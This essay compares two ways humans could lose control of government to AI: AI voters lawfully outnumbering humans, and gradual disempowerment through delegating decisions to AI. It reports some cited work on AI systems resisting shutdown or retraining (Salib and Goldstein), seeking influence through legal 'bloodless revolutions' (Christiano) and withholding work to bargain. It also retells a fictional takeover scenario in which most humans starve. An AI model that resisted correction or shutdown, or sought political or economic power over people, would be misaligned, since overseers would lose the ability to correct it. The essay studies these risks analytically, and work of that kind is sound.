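# Losing Human Control to AI by Election and by Delegation: A Comparison

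## Two ways AI systems could come to govern

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that accounts of humans losing control to artificial intelligence (AI) usually describe a sudden event in which AI systems outmanoeuvre the people in charge. Humans could also lose control in two ways that involve no seizure of power and perhaps no broken law. AI systems could receive the right to vote and outnumber human voters. Or people, firms and governments could hand over so many decisions to AI systems that human choices, including votes, come to matter little. Few writers have compared the two directly, and it is still unclear whether winning elections is a separate route to government by AI or only one form of handing over decisions.

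In one possible future for a parliamentary democracy with 40 million adult citizens, parliament gives the vote to AI systems that pass a legal test of moral standing. Two million of them register, and because software can be copied quickly, their number doubles every year. At a general election five years later, there are 64 million AI voters and 40 million human ones. The party that most of the AI voters support wins and appoints AI ministers. Officials count every human ballot correctly. Human civil servants still draft the bills and run the agencies, but they now carry out the new government's programme. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, hold that democratic principles would entitle such a majority to political control.

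In the other version only humans vote, and every minister is human. AI systems write the bills, brief the ministers, and run the tax office, the benefits agency and much of the police. An opposition party wins an election on a promise to rebuild the pension system. The new minister asks for options, and the AI adviser that shaped the old policy offers three, all close to that policy. Nobody left in the department is able to write a fourth. Parliament debates and passes a bill, and pensions stay much as they were. Kulveit and colleagues describe roughly this kind of state, in which politicians turn to AI systems to learn which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the law already is.

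Both stories are inventions, and each leaves out what the other contains. A real country could easily do both at once.

### Basic terms

A digital mind is an AI system or a brain emulation (a computer simulation of a brain) that has interests that matter morally, or that many people believe has them. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts, defined the term more narrowly, as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. That suited forecasting, where everyone had to be reasoning about the same thing. The wider definition works better for questions about voting, because a legislature would act on what its members and their voters believe, and they could be wrong in either direction. The experts' median estimate was a 50% chance that digital minds in the narrow sense will exist by 2050, though Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably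 contains too many people who find the idea plausible.

Enfranchisement means legally giving a class of beings the right to vote. Electoral displacement happens when enfranchised AI systems lawfully decide elections and humans lose control of government as a result.

Delegation means handing a decision to an AI system, whether or not a human remains formally responsible for it. A minister who signs an AI-written bill after a quick look has delegated most of the decision, even though the minister is still legally responsible. Through delegation across the economy, culture and the state, people could lose their influence without anyone coordinating a seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment.

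They also distinguish two sources of human influence. Explicit control is influence people exert on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit dependence is the influence people have because institutions need their work, taxes and compliance. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, so it cannot ignore them completely. After the election won by AI voters, humans have lost explicit control of parliament, but the state still depends on its human civil servants. In the country with the unchanged pensions, people can still vote, but most of the institutions' dependence on them has gone.

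### Power and its loss

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes two senses of "power". Power over others is the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do. Power to achieve one's ends is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, especially those that make up a good life. Power over others can be harmless, as in the paper's example of a basketball coach who directs the team with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales calls power over others domination when it is illegitimate.

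The distinction matters because only power over others, which requires someone to dominate, has to come at somebody's expense. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich while everyone else grows healthier, so that everyone gains power to achieve things. As Bales shows, it is therefore a mistake to infer directly that humans are losing power from the fact that AI systems are gaining it. An AI system that makes a benefits agency faster may leave both the agency and the claimants able to do more. Anyone who claims that people lose by this arrangement has to explain how.

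A majority that wins an election holds power over the minority as soon as it takes office, since its laws bind those who voted against them. Whether this amounts to domination depends on legitimacy, and a lawful victory by voters with real moral standing has a far better claim to legitimacy than a coup. Bales allows in a footnote that AI control of a mixed society might be just if the AI systems had moral status and owed their greater influence to their numbers. Bales adds that this would not mean people should welcome such an outcome while they are still deciding whether to create these systems.

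Delegation starts from the other kind of power, the ability to get things done. People adopt AI systems for that ability, and any power over people comes later, if at all. Bales's paper is about AI systems that actively seize power, and it sets aside the case where wide deployment makes the world too complex for people to shape. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which fits this case more easily. On that definition, humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it. In the pension story, the minister has failed even if no AI system was trying to keep the old pensions. AI systems "govern" there only in the sense that their output settles policy. Chin and colleagues add that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher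 up. For example, a government can hand over tax audits and still set the tax rates.

"Disenfranchisement" has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. Bales uses it for humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation, which could happen while every adult still votes. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) uses it for society denying the vote to Emma, a hypothetical AI system with a mind much like a human adult's. No human loses the legal right to vote in either case.

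Losses also differ in depth. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss relative disempowerment when people stay comfortable, and may even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. In a state, this can look like good government, with less crime, better services and regular elections, while citizens and even politicians have little to do with the important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, or live under laws they cannot understand, enforced by a state that treats human input as a source of error. Both imagined countries have reached only relative disempowerment, but either could go further. An AI majority in parliament could rewrite property law, and an automated state could stop maintaining things that only humans need.

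The depth of a loss of control is separate from its duration. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI does not meet this condition, nor does a temporary interruption of human control. This demanding condition applies to both routes. Parties often lose elections and later return to power, so a single defeat by AI voters would not show that the loss was permanent. One would have to show that humans could not win again, change the rules or find allies among the AI voters. Conversely, a legal right to take back control may not be a realistic means of restoring influence. A human parliament may keep the right to switch off the systems that pay pensions, but it can hardly use that right if nobody else can pay them.

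### The position in 2026

No AI system votes in public elections today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that digital people would by default have no legally protected rights. It makes a case for some rights, such as holding property and making contracts, but warns that certain rights could make a gradual or sudden takeover easier.

Some American legislators are moving the opposite way. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported on a bill from Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative, which would confirm that AI cannot count as a person or serve as a shield from criminal liability. Such a statute is an exclusion law, meaning one that declares that AI systems cannot be legal persons, or cannot hold some or all legal rights. Kentucky is not the only case. In May 2026 the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship,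 a research and policy group, published *Denying Personhood to AI*, an analysis of US state legislation on AI's legal status. The policy also has academic support. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that granting personhood to the most advanced AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous, partly because current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious. Legal personhood does not by itself bring the right to vote, since companies are legal persons and do not normally vote. But a country that denies AI systems even the legal status of a company is some way from letting them vote.

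Delegation, by contrast, is already widespread. Algorithms recommend products, trade shares and manage deliveries, and AI systems draft contracts and analyse legal documents. It has reached parliaments too. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) reports that researchers found undisclosed AI-written text in up to 15% of parliamentary speeches in the United Kingdom and Sweden. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) raises the worry that such text may not reflect what its supposed author intends. It also notes that politicians have long relied on human speechwriters, and that under existing guidelines the human author stays fully responsible.

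This is a mild form of delegation. A member of parliament can read a speech before giving it, and a speech binds nobody. Despite AI's wide use, Kulveit and colleagues judged in 2025 that individual humans still guided most economic activity. Still, delegation to AI is already part of ordinary office work, while the election of AI has not begun anywhere.

### What would make the routes distinct

Two routes to the same outcome can differ in cause, mechanism or remedy, and a difference in one does not guarantee a difference in the others. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly write that the starting points of AI catastrophes in general need not share causes or call for the same safeguards, but may still interact.

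The two ways seem to differ in their cause, meaning what starts the transfer of control. A country would probably enfranchise AI systems because enough people had come to think it unjust to refuse. The argument about Emma is of this type, because she lives under rules that affect her and has no say in them. A country delegates because AI does the work faster or more cheaply, or because its rivals have already delegated. The two causes would be less separate if AI-written media, or lobbying by companies that profit from AI, had produced the sense of injustice.

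Election and delegation differ in how humans lose influence. In an election, they lose it on a known date, when votes are counted and one side has more. Delegation involves no vote count. People stop making a decision, and after a while they may no longer be able to make it.

A remedy is anything that would prevent or undo the transfer of control. An exclusion law barring AI systems from voting would block the electoral route while it was in force, but every ministry could still let AI write its bills. Keeping enough trained people in the ministries would help against delegation, but it would not change the result of an election that AI voters had won.

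Two counterfactual tests help to check whether the mechanisms are separate. One is to ask whether AI systems could win control of a government in a country that had delegated little to them. In the story of the 64 million AI voters, humans do all the work of government, which suggests that they could. But 64 million digital minds need computers and electricity, and somebody has to pay for them. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware to multiply for as long as its economic output covers its cost. In that case most of the new voters would have jobs, and the economy would have delegated a great deal to them. A rich sponsor might instead pay for copies to get their votes. That would require little delegation, though it might be unclear whether the AI systems or the sponsor had won. The electoral route therefore seems possible with little delegation inside government, but more doubtful with little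 delegation in the economy.

The other test is whether people could lose control through delegation while the electorate remained entirely human. No AI system has to vote in the pension story, so the idea is at least coherent. It is less clear whether a determined electorate would let things go that far. The proposal in *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) is close to the line between delegation and enfranchisement. Each citizen would have an AI agent that reads every bill and votes on it according to the citizen's preferences. AI systems would then cast all the votes on legislation, but this would still be delegation, because the right to vote would belong to the citizen and copying an agent would add no votes. If citizens stopped checking what their agents did, they would have delegated explicit control itself.

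If the answer to both tests is yes, neither route needs the other. If AI systems could win elections only after heavy delegation, that would show only that electoral displacement depends on delegation, not that it is a kind of delegation. The definitions do overlap at one point. A parliament that enfranchises AI systems gives them a share in deciding who governs, which on a broad reading is also delegation. But a delegate decides on behalf of somebody who can, at least in principle, take the decision back. An enfranchised AI system would vote on its own behalf and by right, and humans who wanted to withdraw that right by ordinary legislation would need a majority in a parliament that AI voters had helped to elect.

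## The view that winning elections is a separate route

The argument for a separate electoral route has four premises, none of which involves delegating decisions to AI. First, people come to believe that some AI systems have moral claims of their own. Second, equal treatment then seems to require giving those systems the vote. Third, software is easy to copy, so the new voters can soon outnumber human voters. Fourth, the majority governs in a democracy. If all four are true, humans could lawfully lose control of their government even if they had delegated very little to AI.

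### From moral claims to the vote

Commercial pressure will probably push the public both toward and away from believing that AI systems have feelings. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out, customers will want AI companions, convincing imitations of dead relatives, and assistants with coherent memories, so companies will probably build systems that act as if they have feelings, whether or not they do. But the same companies have reason to train their systems to deny being sentient or to say they prefer to serve, because moral status would be inconvenient in a product. The public could easily end up wrong in either direction about whether AI systems have feelings.

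The moral claim may not depend on feelings. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from the philosopher John Rawls's view that anyone with two "moral powers" counts as a full member of society in questions of political justice. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, roughly the ability to cooperate with others on fair terms and for the right reasons. The other is the capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so a system that feels nothing could in principle be a person and be entitled to vote. They do not think current AI systems have these powers, and they expect developers would have to build them in deliberately. If they are right, Hoel and Aguirre's point that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious would not settle who may vote.

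Some readers will take this as a reason to drop Rawls's definition. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider that a defensible response, and Lazar briefly defended it in earlier work. But they object that the state would then decide who has basic rights by relying on a theory of mind that many reasonable citizens reject.

A being can have moral claims without having a right to vote. Governments have to take children's interests into account, but no country lets six-year-olds vote. The argument from moral claims to voting rights therefore applies only to AI systems with something like an adult's understanding. Emma, the imagined system in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, has that understanding, and the paper argues that rational agents with such capacities have a significant interest in having a say over the arrangements they live under. Emma's makers do not even let her form political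 opinions, because they want a product that offends no customers.

Emma's makers could try to avoid the problem by training her to want no political role. The paper finds this kind of solution unpromising for her treatment in general, because the training that produces her consent would itself need her consent, and it involves deceiving her and rewriting her values.

A state could also argue that it may favour its own community, as states already do when they spend more on citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom reply that this would not exclude digital minds that have joined the community as administrators, advisers, factory workers or personal assistants. Delegation would then strengthen the case for giving digital minds the vote, because the more jobs a society gives them, the harder it will be to treat them as outsiders. The electoral route can therefore be separate in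 principle but still get much of its support from delegation.

Shulman and Bostrom allow that some unequal treatment could be fair. Digital minds could differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's, and the duties owed to them would differ too. That gives a legislature some grounds to refuse the vote to very unfamiliar minds, but few grounds to refuse it to an emulation of a human brain, which differs from existing voters mainly in what it is made of.

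### From one voter to a majority

The argument for Emma's vote is about a single mind, and it becomes much harder to accept when that mind can copy itself. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) calls this dilemma the "Copy or Vote Paradox". In his scenario, a machine announces that it is self-aware, and nobody can show otherwise. It has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, in which the US Supreme Court called procreation a basic civil right, so it claims a right to copy itself, the only way it knows to reproduce. The copies think they should count towards representation in Congress, and eventually they ask for the vote. Calo argues that granting both rights to beings that can copy themselves indefinitely would overwhelm the system of government. The state would have to take one right away, and it is unclear which.

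The United States divides seats in the House of Representatives among the states by population, including children and other residents who cannot vote. If AI copies counted as residents, states with many data centres would gain seats before any copy had voted.

Calo used the paradox only to show how strange such questions would become, then set it aside because he saw little reason to expect human-like AI in the foreseeable future. But by 2026, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar described AI systems that approach or exceed human abilities across a growing range of activities. In The Boston Globe's *robots need civil rights too* (2017), Calo traced the difficulty to biological assumptions throughout the US Constitution. An AI system might make ten million versions of itself every second. It might also have an adult's mind on its first day and still have to wait 35 years to run for president.

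A minimum voting age raises the same problem. If the law counted calendar years, a minimum age of 18 would keep new copies out of the next few elections. But Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds with enough hardware could think at least thousands of times faster than people. At a thousand times human speed, a digital mind would live through 18 years of experience in less than a week, so it could reasonably object to a law that measures maturity in calendar years.

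Shulman and Bostrom, who cite Calo on this point, note that a digital majority's political control would extend to transfer payments and the system of property rights. They give the example of a state that pays a universal basic income because AI has caused mass unemployment, where digital minds have as strong a claim to the income as humans do. As digital minds multiply, an equal payment has to fall towards what one of them needs to survive, which is less than a human needs. If the state instead spends the money where it does the most good, humans may do even worse, since a sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. A human majority could avoid both results by favouring humans or restricting copying, but a human minority could not pass such rules without digital minds' votes.

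The claim that democratic principles entitle the majority to control assumes that nobody changes the rules, and Shulman and Bostrom do not predict that countries will leave them unchanged. They suggest, for instance, that whoever creates a copy might have to share a vote with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that without a rule of this kind, "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to the digital beings that copied themselves fastest. Those beings might not represent digital minds in general, because a system with modest ambitions and no wish to multiply would lose to one that wanted as many descendants as possible.

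### Many votes and little money

The effect of copying on wages shows most clearly how the two routes differ. If digital minds multiply as long as they earn enough to cover their running costs, each new one competes for work with the existing ones, so wages can fall until they only just cover those costs. Shulman and Bostrom call this level machine subsistence. But if each copy has a vote, the copying that makes digital minds poorer also gives them more votes.

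In the earlier example of a country with 40 million human voters, imagined digital minds might each cost $1,000 a year to run. If there are two million of them and each earns $20,000 a year, together they have $38 billion a year left after costs and about 5% of the vote. If their number later grows to 64 million and competition pushes the wage down to $1,000, they have nothing left after costs but 62% of the vote. These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. If *N* digital minds each earn a wage *w* and cost *c* to run, their combined surplus is *N*(*w* − *c*), which disappears as the wage falls to the running cost. With *H* human voters, the digital share of the vote is *N*/(*N* + *H*), which rises with every copy.

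The digital workers would also have little bargaining power. Employers would depend on digital labour as a whole but not on any particular digital mind. If one asked for better pay, its employer could delete it and immediately start a copy of the newest version. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could lead employers to do this very often. A strike would work only if every system able to do the job joined in, and an employer could look for or commission one that would not join.

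In gradual disempowerment, humans become economically dependent on AI before they lose political influence. In the wage example, a poor and replaceable group wins political power first and can then use it to become rich, by voting itself transfers or a share of the hardware. Someone who watched only wealth and bargaining power would see no sign of danger from these voters before they won.

The same policy can also affect economic power and voting power in opposite ways. A strict limit on copying digital minds would make them scarcer, which would raise their pay but reduce their votes, and removing the limit would do the reverse. A government could not keep digital minds weak in both respects through copying rules alone.

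The argument has limits, because some digital minds could become wealthy, for example by owning patents or by being the only emulation of a famous musician. Low wages for digital minds would also not make humans rich by comparison, since humans compete in the same labour market, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that wages that cover a machine's subsistence may be too little for a human to live on. The humans with economic power would mostly be those who owned land, shares or computers. Poor humans might vote with the digital majority to redistribute these owners' wealth, at least until the two groups began competing for the same payments.

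A more serious difficulty is that a digital mind with no savings exists only while somebody runs it. If the owner of the hardware can switch off a million voters the night before an election, or start a million more, the owner controls the electoral roll. It would be odd to say that the AI systems governed in that case, just as it would be with the rich sponsor who pays for copies. To take charge through elections, digital minds would need legal protection against deletion, or hardware of their own, as well as the vote. A society that had granted them the vote on moral grounds might well grant these too, but humans could refuse.

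*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that such additional rights could ease a gradual or sudden takeover, because they would also strengthen AI systems outside elections. A right to own property, for instance, would let digital minds build up economic influence that they could not gain on low wages. But the paper also gives a reason for granting freedoms, which is that AI systems that can pursue their goals openly have less reason to deceive people or seize power. By that reasoning, the chance of winning an election might make a coup less likely, and humans would have to choose between the two risks.

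### Influence without numbers, and power given willingly

Digital minds might not need a majority to dominate politics. Human politics developed around a limited range of personalities, and digital minds could fall outside that range. One could be more committed to a cause than any human has ever been, and never show signs of boredom, ambition or greed. Voters who distrust politicians' motives might find such a leader very attractive. A few thousand such minds could start movements and keep them going for decades, while humans cast nearly all the votes.

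This possibility matters because no limit on copying would prevent it, but it only weakly supports the view that winning elections is a separate route. Humans would cast the deciding votes, and a sufficiently persuasive AI system could have the same influence without the right to vote. Having that right would add only a little, though the right to stand for office would add more, since the movement's leader could then take power directly.

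Humans could also give up power willingly, to digital minds whose values they share. In most accounts of AI takeover, something has gone wrong with the AI's goals, but that isn't necessary here. People might give digital minds the vote out of a sense of justice, knowing that humans will probably be outvoted. The new majority might then reason about fairness as the human majority did, and still decide against humans.

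Training AI systems to share human values would not guarantee that they put humans first. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human life for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life for one month of human life. In a shortage, a voter who cared equally about everyone would then have a strong reason to give the energy to the digital minds. In a world without digital minds, the same values would have led that voter to support generous help for needy humans.

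Digital minds that won elections could still treat humans well. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to one side with a compromise that leaves humans 0.01% of them. They suggest that if digital minds make the world astronomically richer, that share might be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything. People would then have lost control of government but would live better than anyone does today. Whether that counts as a disaster depends on how much one values self-government for its own sake.

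People usually delegate to AI willingly, so willingness does not distinguish the electoral route from delegation. The two routes differ in what people agree to. A minister who adopts an AI adviser agrees to faster briefings, and nobody asks the public whether it wants AI to run the department. A parliament that gives digital minds the vote has to debate who will govern. Even then, the consent is collective. Many citizens may have voted against the change, and later generations will not have voted on it at all.

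### Counting artificial persons

"One person, one vote" works only if officials can count the persons. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that artificial persons would break this assumption, because an AI system could split into many duplicates, merge them again or restore itself from an earlier copy. They doubt there is a clear answer to how many persons such a system contains, or how many votes it should have in a fair election. Shulman and Bostrom likewise leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice.

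Suppose one system runs as ten thousand copies on polling day. If officials count running copies, it gets ten thousand votes, and it could create the copies the day before and merge them the day after. If officials count systems, it gets one vote. That seems fair for copies a few seconds old, but much less fair for copies that have spent ten years in different jobs with different friends. Officials could instead count copies separately once their memories have diverged far enough, but somebody would have to decide how far is enough. Very short lives complicate the count further. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a language model that runs for only a few minutes could be sentient, but find it much less clear that it could be a person, because Rawls's moral powers belong to someone who exercises them over a whole life.

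Howells-Whitaker and Lazar nonetheless do not reject AI voting. They maintain that a being with the two moral powers has a person's standing, even if that complicates political theory, or life, but they reject extending existing human rights to such beings unchanged. Their objection therefore leaves the moral case for enfranchisement intact but weakens the step from there to an AI majority, because ten thousand copies may all deserve political standing without deserving ten thousand votes.

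A strict counting rule could stop a single system from copying itself into a majority, and it need not be unfair. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if humans could duplicate themselves, countries would probably change their constitutions so that elections did not depend on who could afford the most clones, and that a rule acceptable for humans in that case may be acceptable for digital minds. But a rule of one vote per system could still allow an AI majority, because companies could produce millions of systems that really were different. If small differences were enough for systems to count separately, this might cost little more than copying. Only a rule that tied votes to something nobody could multiply cheaply, or that fixed the digital share of the vote in advance, would close the route completely.

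The problem of counting therefore changes how AI systems could win elections, and how quickly, but does not rule out their winning. It also makes the choice of a counting rule, a technical decision, unusually important. A legislature elected only by humans would have to make that choice before the first mixed election, probably with little idea of how many digital minds would exist ten years later.

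## The view that elections are one case of delegation

By the time a legislature had to choose a counting rule for AI voters, AI systems would probably already be doing much of the country's work. One can therefore argue that humans would lose control earlier, as people and institutions came to rely on AI, and that the right to vote, if AI systems ever received it, would only write that loss into law. The best support for this view is the theory of gradual disempowerment, though Kulveit and colleagues make their case without supposing that any AI system votes.

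### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and states mostly give people at least some of what they want, partly because people control them explicitly by voting, striking and boycotting. But Kulveit and colleagues think implicit dependence may matter more. It works even if nobody intends the economy to serve people. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the customer is paid for their own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60% of GDP pays for labour.

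Every society so far has depended on human labour, so it is easy to overlook how much this dependence protects people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other tasks. Somebody still has to decide which sum to do on a calculator. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI could eventually make such decisions too, and replace people in almost every role. People's explicit control would then weaken along with society's dependence on them. Strikes achieve little if AI can do the strikers' jobs, as do boycotts by people with hardly any money to spend. All this could happen simply because firms, officials and consumers each choose the option that looks best to them.

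Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an earlier account of a slow loss of control in the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Christiano worried that machine learning would make easily measured goals much easier to pursue than other goals. One can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Police forces could improve their figures by suppressing complaints, and legislators could pass laws that only seem to solve problems. People would gradually lose the ability to steer, perhaps without ever agreeing that something had gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues cite the essay, but they emphasize institutions ceasing to need people more than they emphasize bad measures.

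The second half of Christiano's essay is about AI systems that do seek influence. He suggests that they could bring about "bloodless revolutions" by operating legally, among other means. Winning an election would fit that description, although he does not mention AI voters.

### What a state needs from its citizens

In their argument about the state, Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their subjects because they relied on them for money, work and military service. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. AI could weaken this reliance in taxation, the security forces and the legal system.

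Most governments get much of their revenue from taxing people's work, so they benefit when citizens are educated and productive. If AI systems produced most of a country's income, the government could rely on taxes from AI companies and would get little return from spending on schools. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue and are less responsive to their citizens.

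Human police and soldiers limit a government in two ways. They come from the population, so they could overthrow a government that treated it too badly, or stand aside while others did. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Automated forces would remove both limits. With good enough surveillance, a government might also be able to stop protests before they began, and citizens would lose revolution as a last resort.

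In the legal system, people use their judgement to soften the rules at every level, down to the clerk who accepts a form a day late. AI systems could take over much of the drafting, interpretation and enforcement of laws, and the laws might also become too complex for people to use without AI help. Citizens' rights against the state are themselves laws, so people could keep those rights on paper but be unable to use them.

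These changes would make it less risky for a government to ignore its citizens. Today, a government that cancelled an election would risk unpaid taxes, disobedient soldiers and hostile judges. After thorough automation, those risks might be very small.

### Why governments would adopt AI anyway

A government could foresee all this and still automate, because a state that relied on human staff might fall behind rivals that used AI for defence and economic planning. Christiano similarly expected that states that tried to slow down would quickly lose ground, both economically and militarily. AI administrators would also work around the clock, apply rules more consistently and probably cost less than human officials in the long run. They would give rulers tighter control too, since AI officials would not take bribes, build up their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience, as long as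 the state could control them. But human officials' ability to object now helps protect citizens.

Competition puts more pressure on states to automate some institutions than others. A country can keep human clerks in its pension office for decades and lose only some money, but a country with a much weaker army than its neighbour's may lose a war. Competition therefore explains why states would automate their armed forces, and the industries that pay for them, better than it explains why they would hand over courts or welfare offices, where a government could usually afford to keep people if it wanted to.

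Firms face a harsher version of the same pressure, because a company that insists on human oversight of every decision may lose its customers to one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues add that workers and employers have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to replace it. For example, if young people stop training as tax lawyers because they expect AI to do the job, there will be fewer human tax lawyers to choose from even if the AI arrives late.

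Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, culture and the state can harm people as easily as it can help them. Voters could elect a government that keeps companies in check through regulation, for example. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape both policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from automation could do the same with more money and better tools.

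Attempts to fix the problem can also move it elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can buy what they need again, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Giving voters more power over the state would help only if their views were sound, but by then AI might produce most of what they read and watch. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms behind this scenario and a similar one. But even a partial shift of dependence from people to AI could affect who gets the vote.

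### How the vote could follow from delegation

If gradual disempowerment is the underlying process, AI electoral victories might be only a late stage of it. This argument is pieced together from several sources, none of which makes it in full, and goes roughly as follows. Companies copy AI systems because the copies do profitable work. Governments then grant these systems legal rights because the rights are useful to business. Once the state depends on the systems, they can bargain for the vote, and by then there are enough of them to win elections.

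The first of these steps follows from Shulman and Bostrom's point that digital minds will multiply for as long as they earn more than they cost. On this account, the future AI electorate is the AI workforce. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees" and then being unable to reverse the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose reversing it. These workers would have the power of a majority without an election, so giving them the vote would add little.

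There is also a serious argument that granting AI systems rights would help humans survive. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from present law, under which an AI system is property and its owner can switch it off or retrain it whenever its goals turn out to be wrong. A capable system would therefore have reason to resist. In their model, humans and the AI system each do best by disabling the other first, even though both would be better off at peace. A legal right not to be switched off would not solve this, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI grew more capable. Salib and Goldstein instead propose the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Humans could then trade computing power for a cancer cure, for example, and the value of future trades would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

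Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* adds an argument from economic growth. An AI system with goals of its own has little reason to work hard or invent anything if its owner takes all the proceeds. The article cites research finding that abolishing serfdom in Russia raised industrial output by 39% to 86%. A government could accept either argument without believing that AI systems deserve anything.

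The closest published match to the whole sequence is a fictional scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025). AI systems begin as advisers to politicians who all but promise to approve whatever the systems recommend. Some countries later grant AI systems individual rights, and these systems then run for office. Robots join the workforce as legal persons with their own unions, and soon produce and consume most of what the economy makes. Humans become a minority of voters. Solar panels and machinery replace farmland, and most of the remaining humans starve.

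Critch and Tsimerman present this story as a possibility to avoid, and it is not evidence that events would take this course. It does show how the two routes could merge. AI advisers are making policy before any AI system can stand for office, and humans lose their economic importance at about the same time as their majority. But the robots gain their rights through a moral argument, not for the commercial reasons given in the reconstruction. People come to see their robots as friends, and many argue that society is treating the robots as slaves. Some robots argue for their own sentience because people have trained or asked them to.

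### Bargaining for the vote

A state that depended on AI workers could pay them in money or computing power and keep the vote for humans. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) suggest why payment might not be enough. They argue that rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people, who were likely to tax them, because the elites feared revolution. During a slump or after a war, an elite could calm the poor with generous payments, but everyone knew that the payments might stop once the danger had passed. Extending the vote made the promise of future payments credible, because the poor could then set taxes themselves.

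Much of the history fits this view. When Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in Britain in 1831, he said the aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots broke out in Hyde Park in July 1866, shortly before the reform of 1867 increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. In Sweden, conservatives gave way in 1918, when labour protests had begun to look like the start of a revolution.

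A simple version of the model shows when a group needs the vote. Suppose that redistribution is worth *T* a year to a poor person, that each future year counts *β* times as much as the year before it, and that the poor seriously threaten revolution in any year with probability *q*. Under elite rule the poor receive *T* only in years when they are a threat, but in a democracy they receive it every year. During unrest, the vote is therefore worth *β*(1 − *q*)*T*/(1 − *β*) more to them than the best promise the elite can make.

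With *T* at £100 and *β* at 0.95, that difference is £1,710 if the threat arises in one year out of ten, but only £190 if it arises in nine years out of ten. A group that is nearly always dangerous gains less from the vote, because the elite has to keep paying it anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state long before full democracy. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) corrects the paper, so the historical evidence is more reliable than the finer details of the model.

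Applied to AI, the theory supports the reconstruction only in some circumstances. AI systems that could shut down the tax office on any day of the year would be a constant threat, so they might do nearly as well from regular payments as from the vote. Systems that could cause disruption now but expected a newer version to replace them next year would have far more reason to demand the vote at once. Yet systems that an employer can delete and replace overnight usually have little power to cause disruption, so the bargaining argument works best for those that are hard to replace today but expect to be easy to replace soon.

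A deeper problem is that delegation can make AI indispensable without giving it any bargaining power. In Tilly's account, states needed their subjects, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's, elites feared the people they ruled. In both cases the people could refuse to cooperate. Governments would want AI officials partly because such officials do not refuse. A state can depend completely on its power stations, but they cannot bargain with it. To bargain for the vote, AI systems would need aims of their own and some ability to withhold their work. They would have these only if developers had failed to make them obedient or had deliberately allowed them to refuse.

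### What commerce and competition leave unexplained

Acemoglu and Robinson attribute votes for women in Britain mostly to a change in social values rather than to fear. The suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they never seriously threatened the state. Moral conviction can therefore extend the vote without much help from threats. Arguments like the one about Emma, the imagined AI system with an adult's understanding, appeal to such conviction.

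Acemoglu and Robinson think values could decide whether women got the vote because women's votes did not have major consequences for redistribution from rich to poor. Votes for digital minds could have enormous consequences, since a digital majority would control welfare payments and property law. By the same reasoning, humans would resist much harder, and conviction alone might not be enough to win digital minds the vote. The exception would be a legislature that acted early, when there were only a few thousand brain emulations. The consequences of giving them the vote would look trivial then, although most of the copying could come later.

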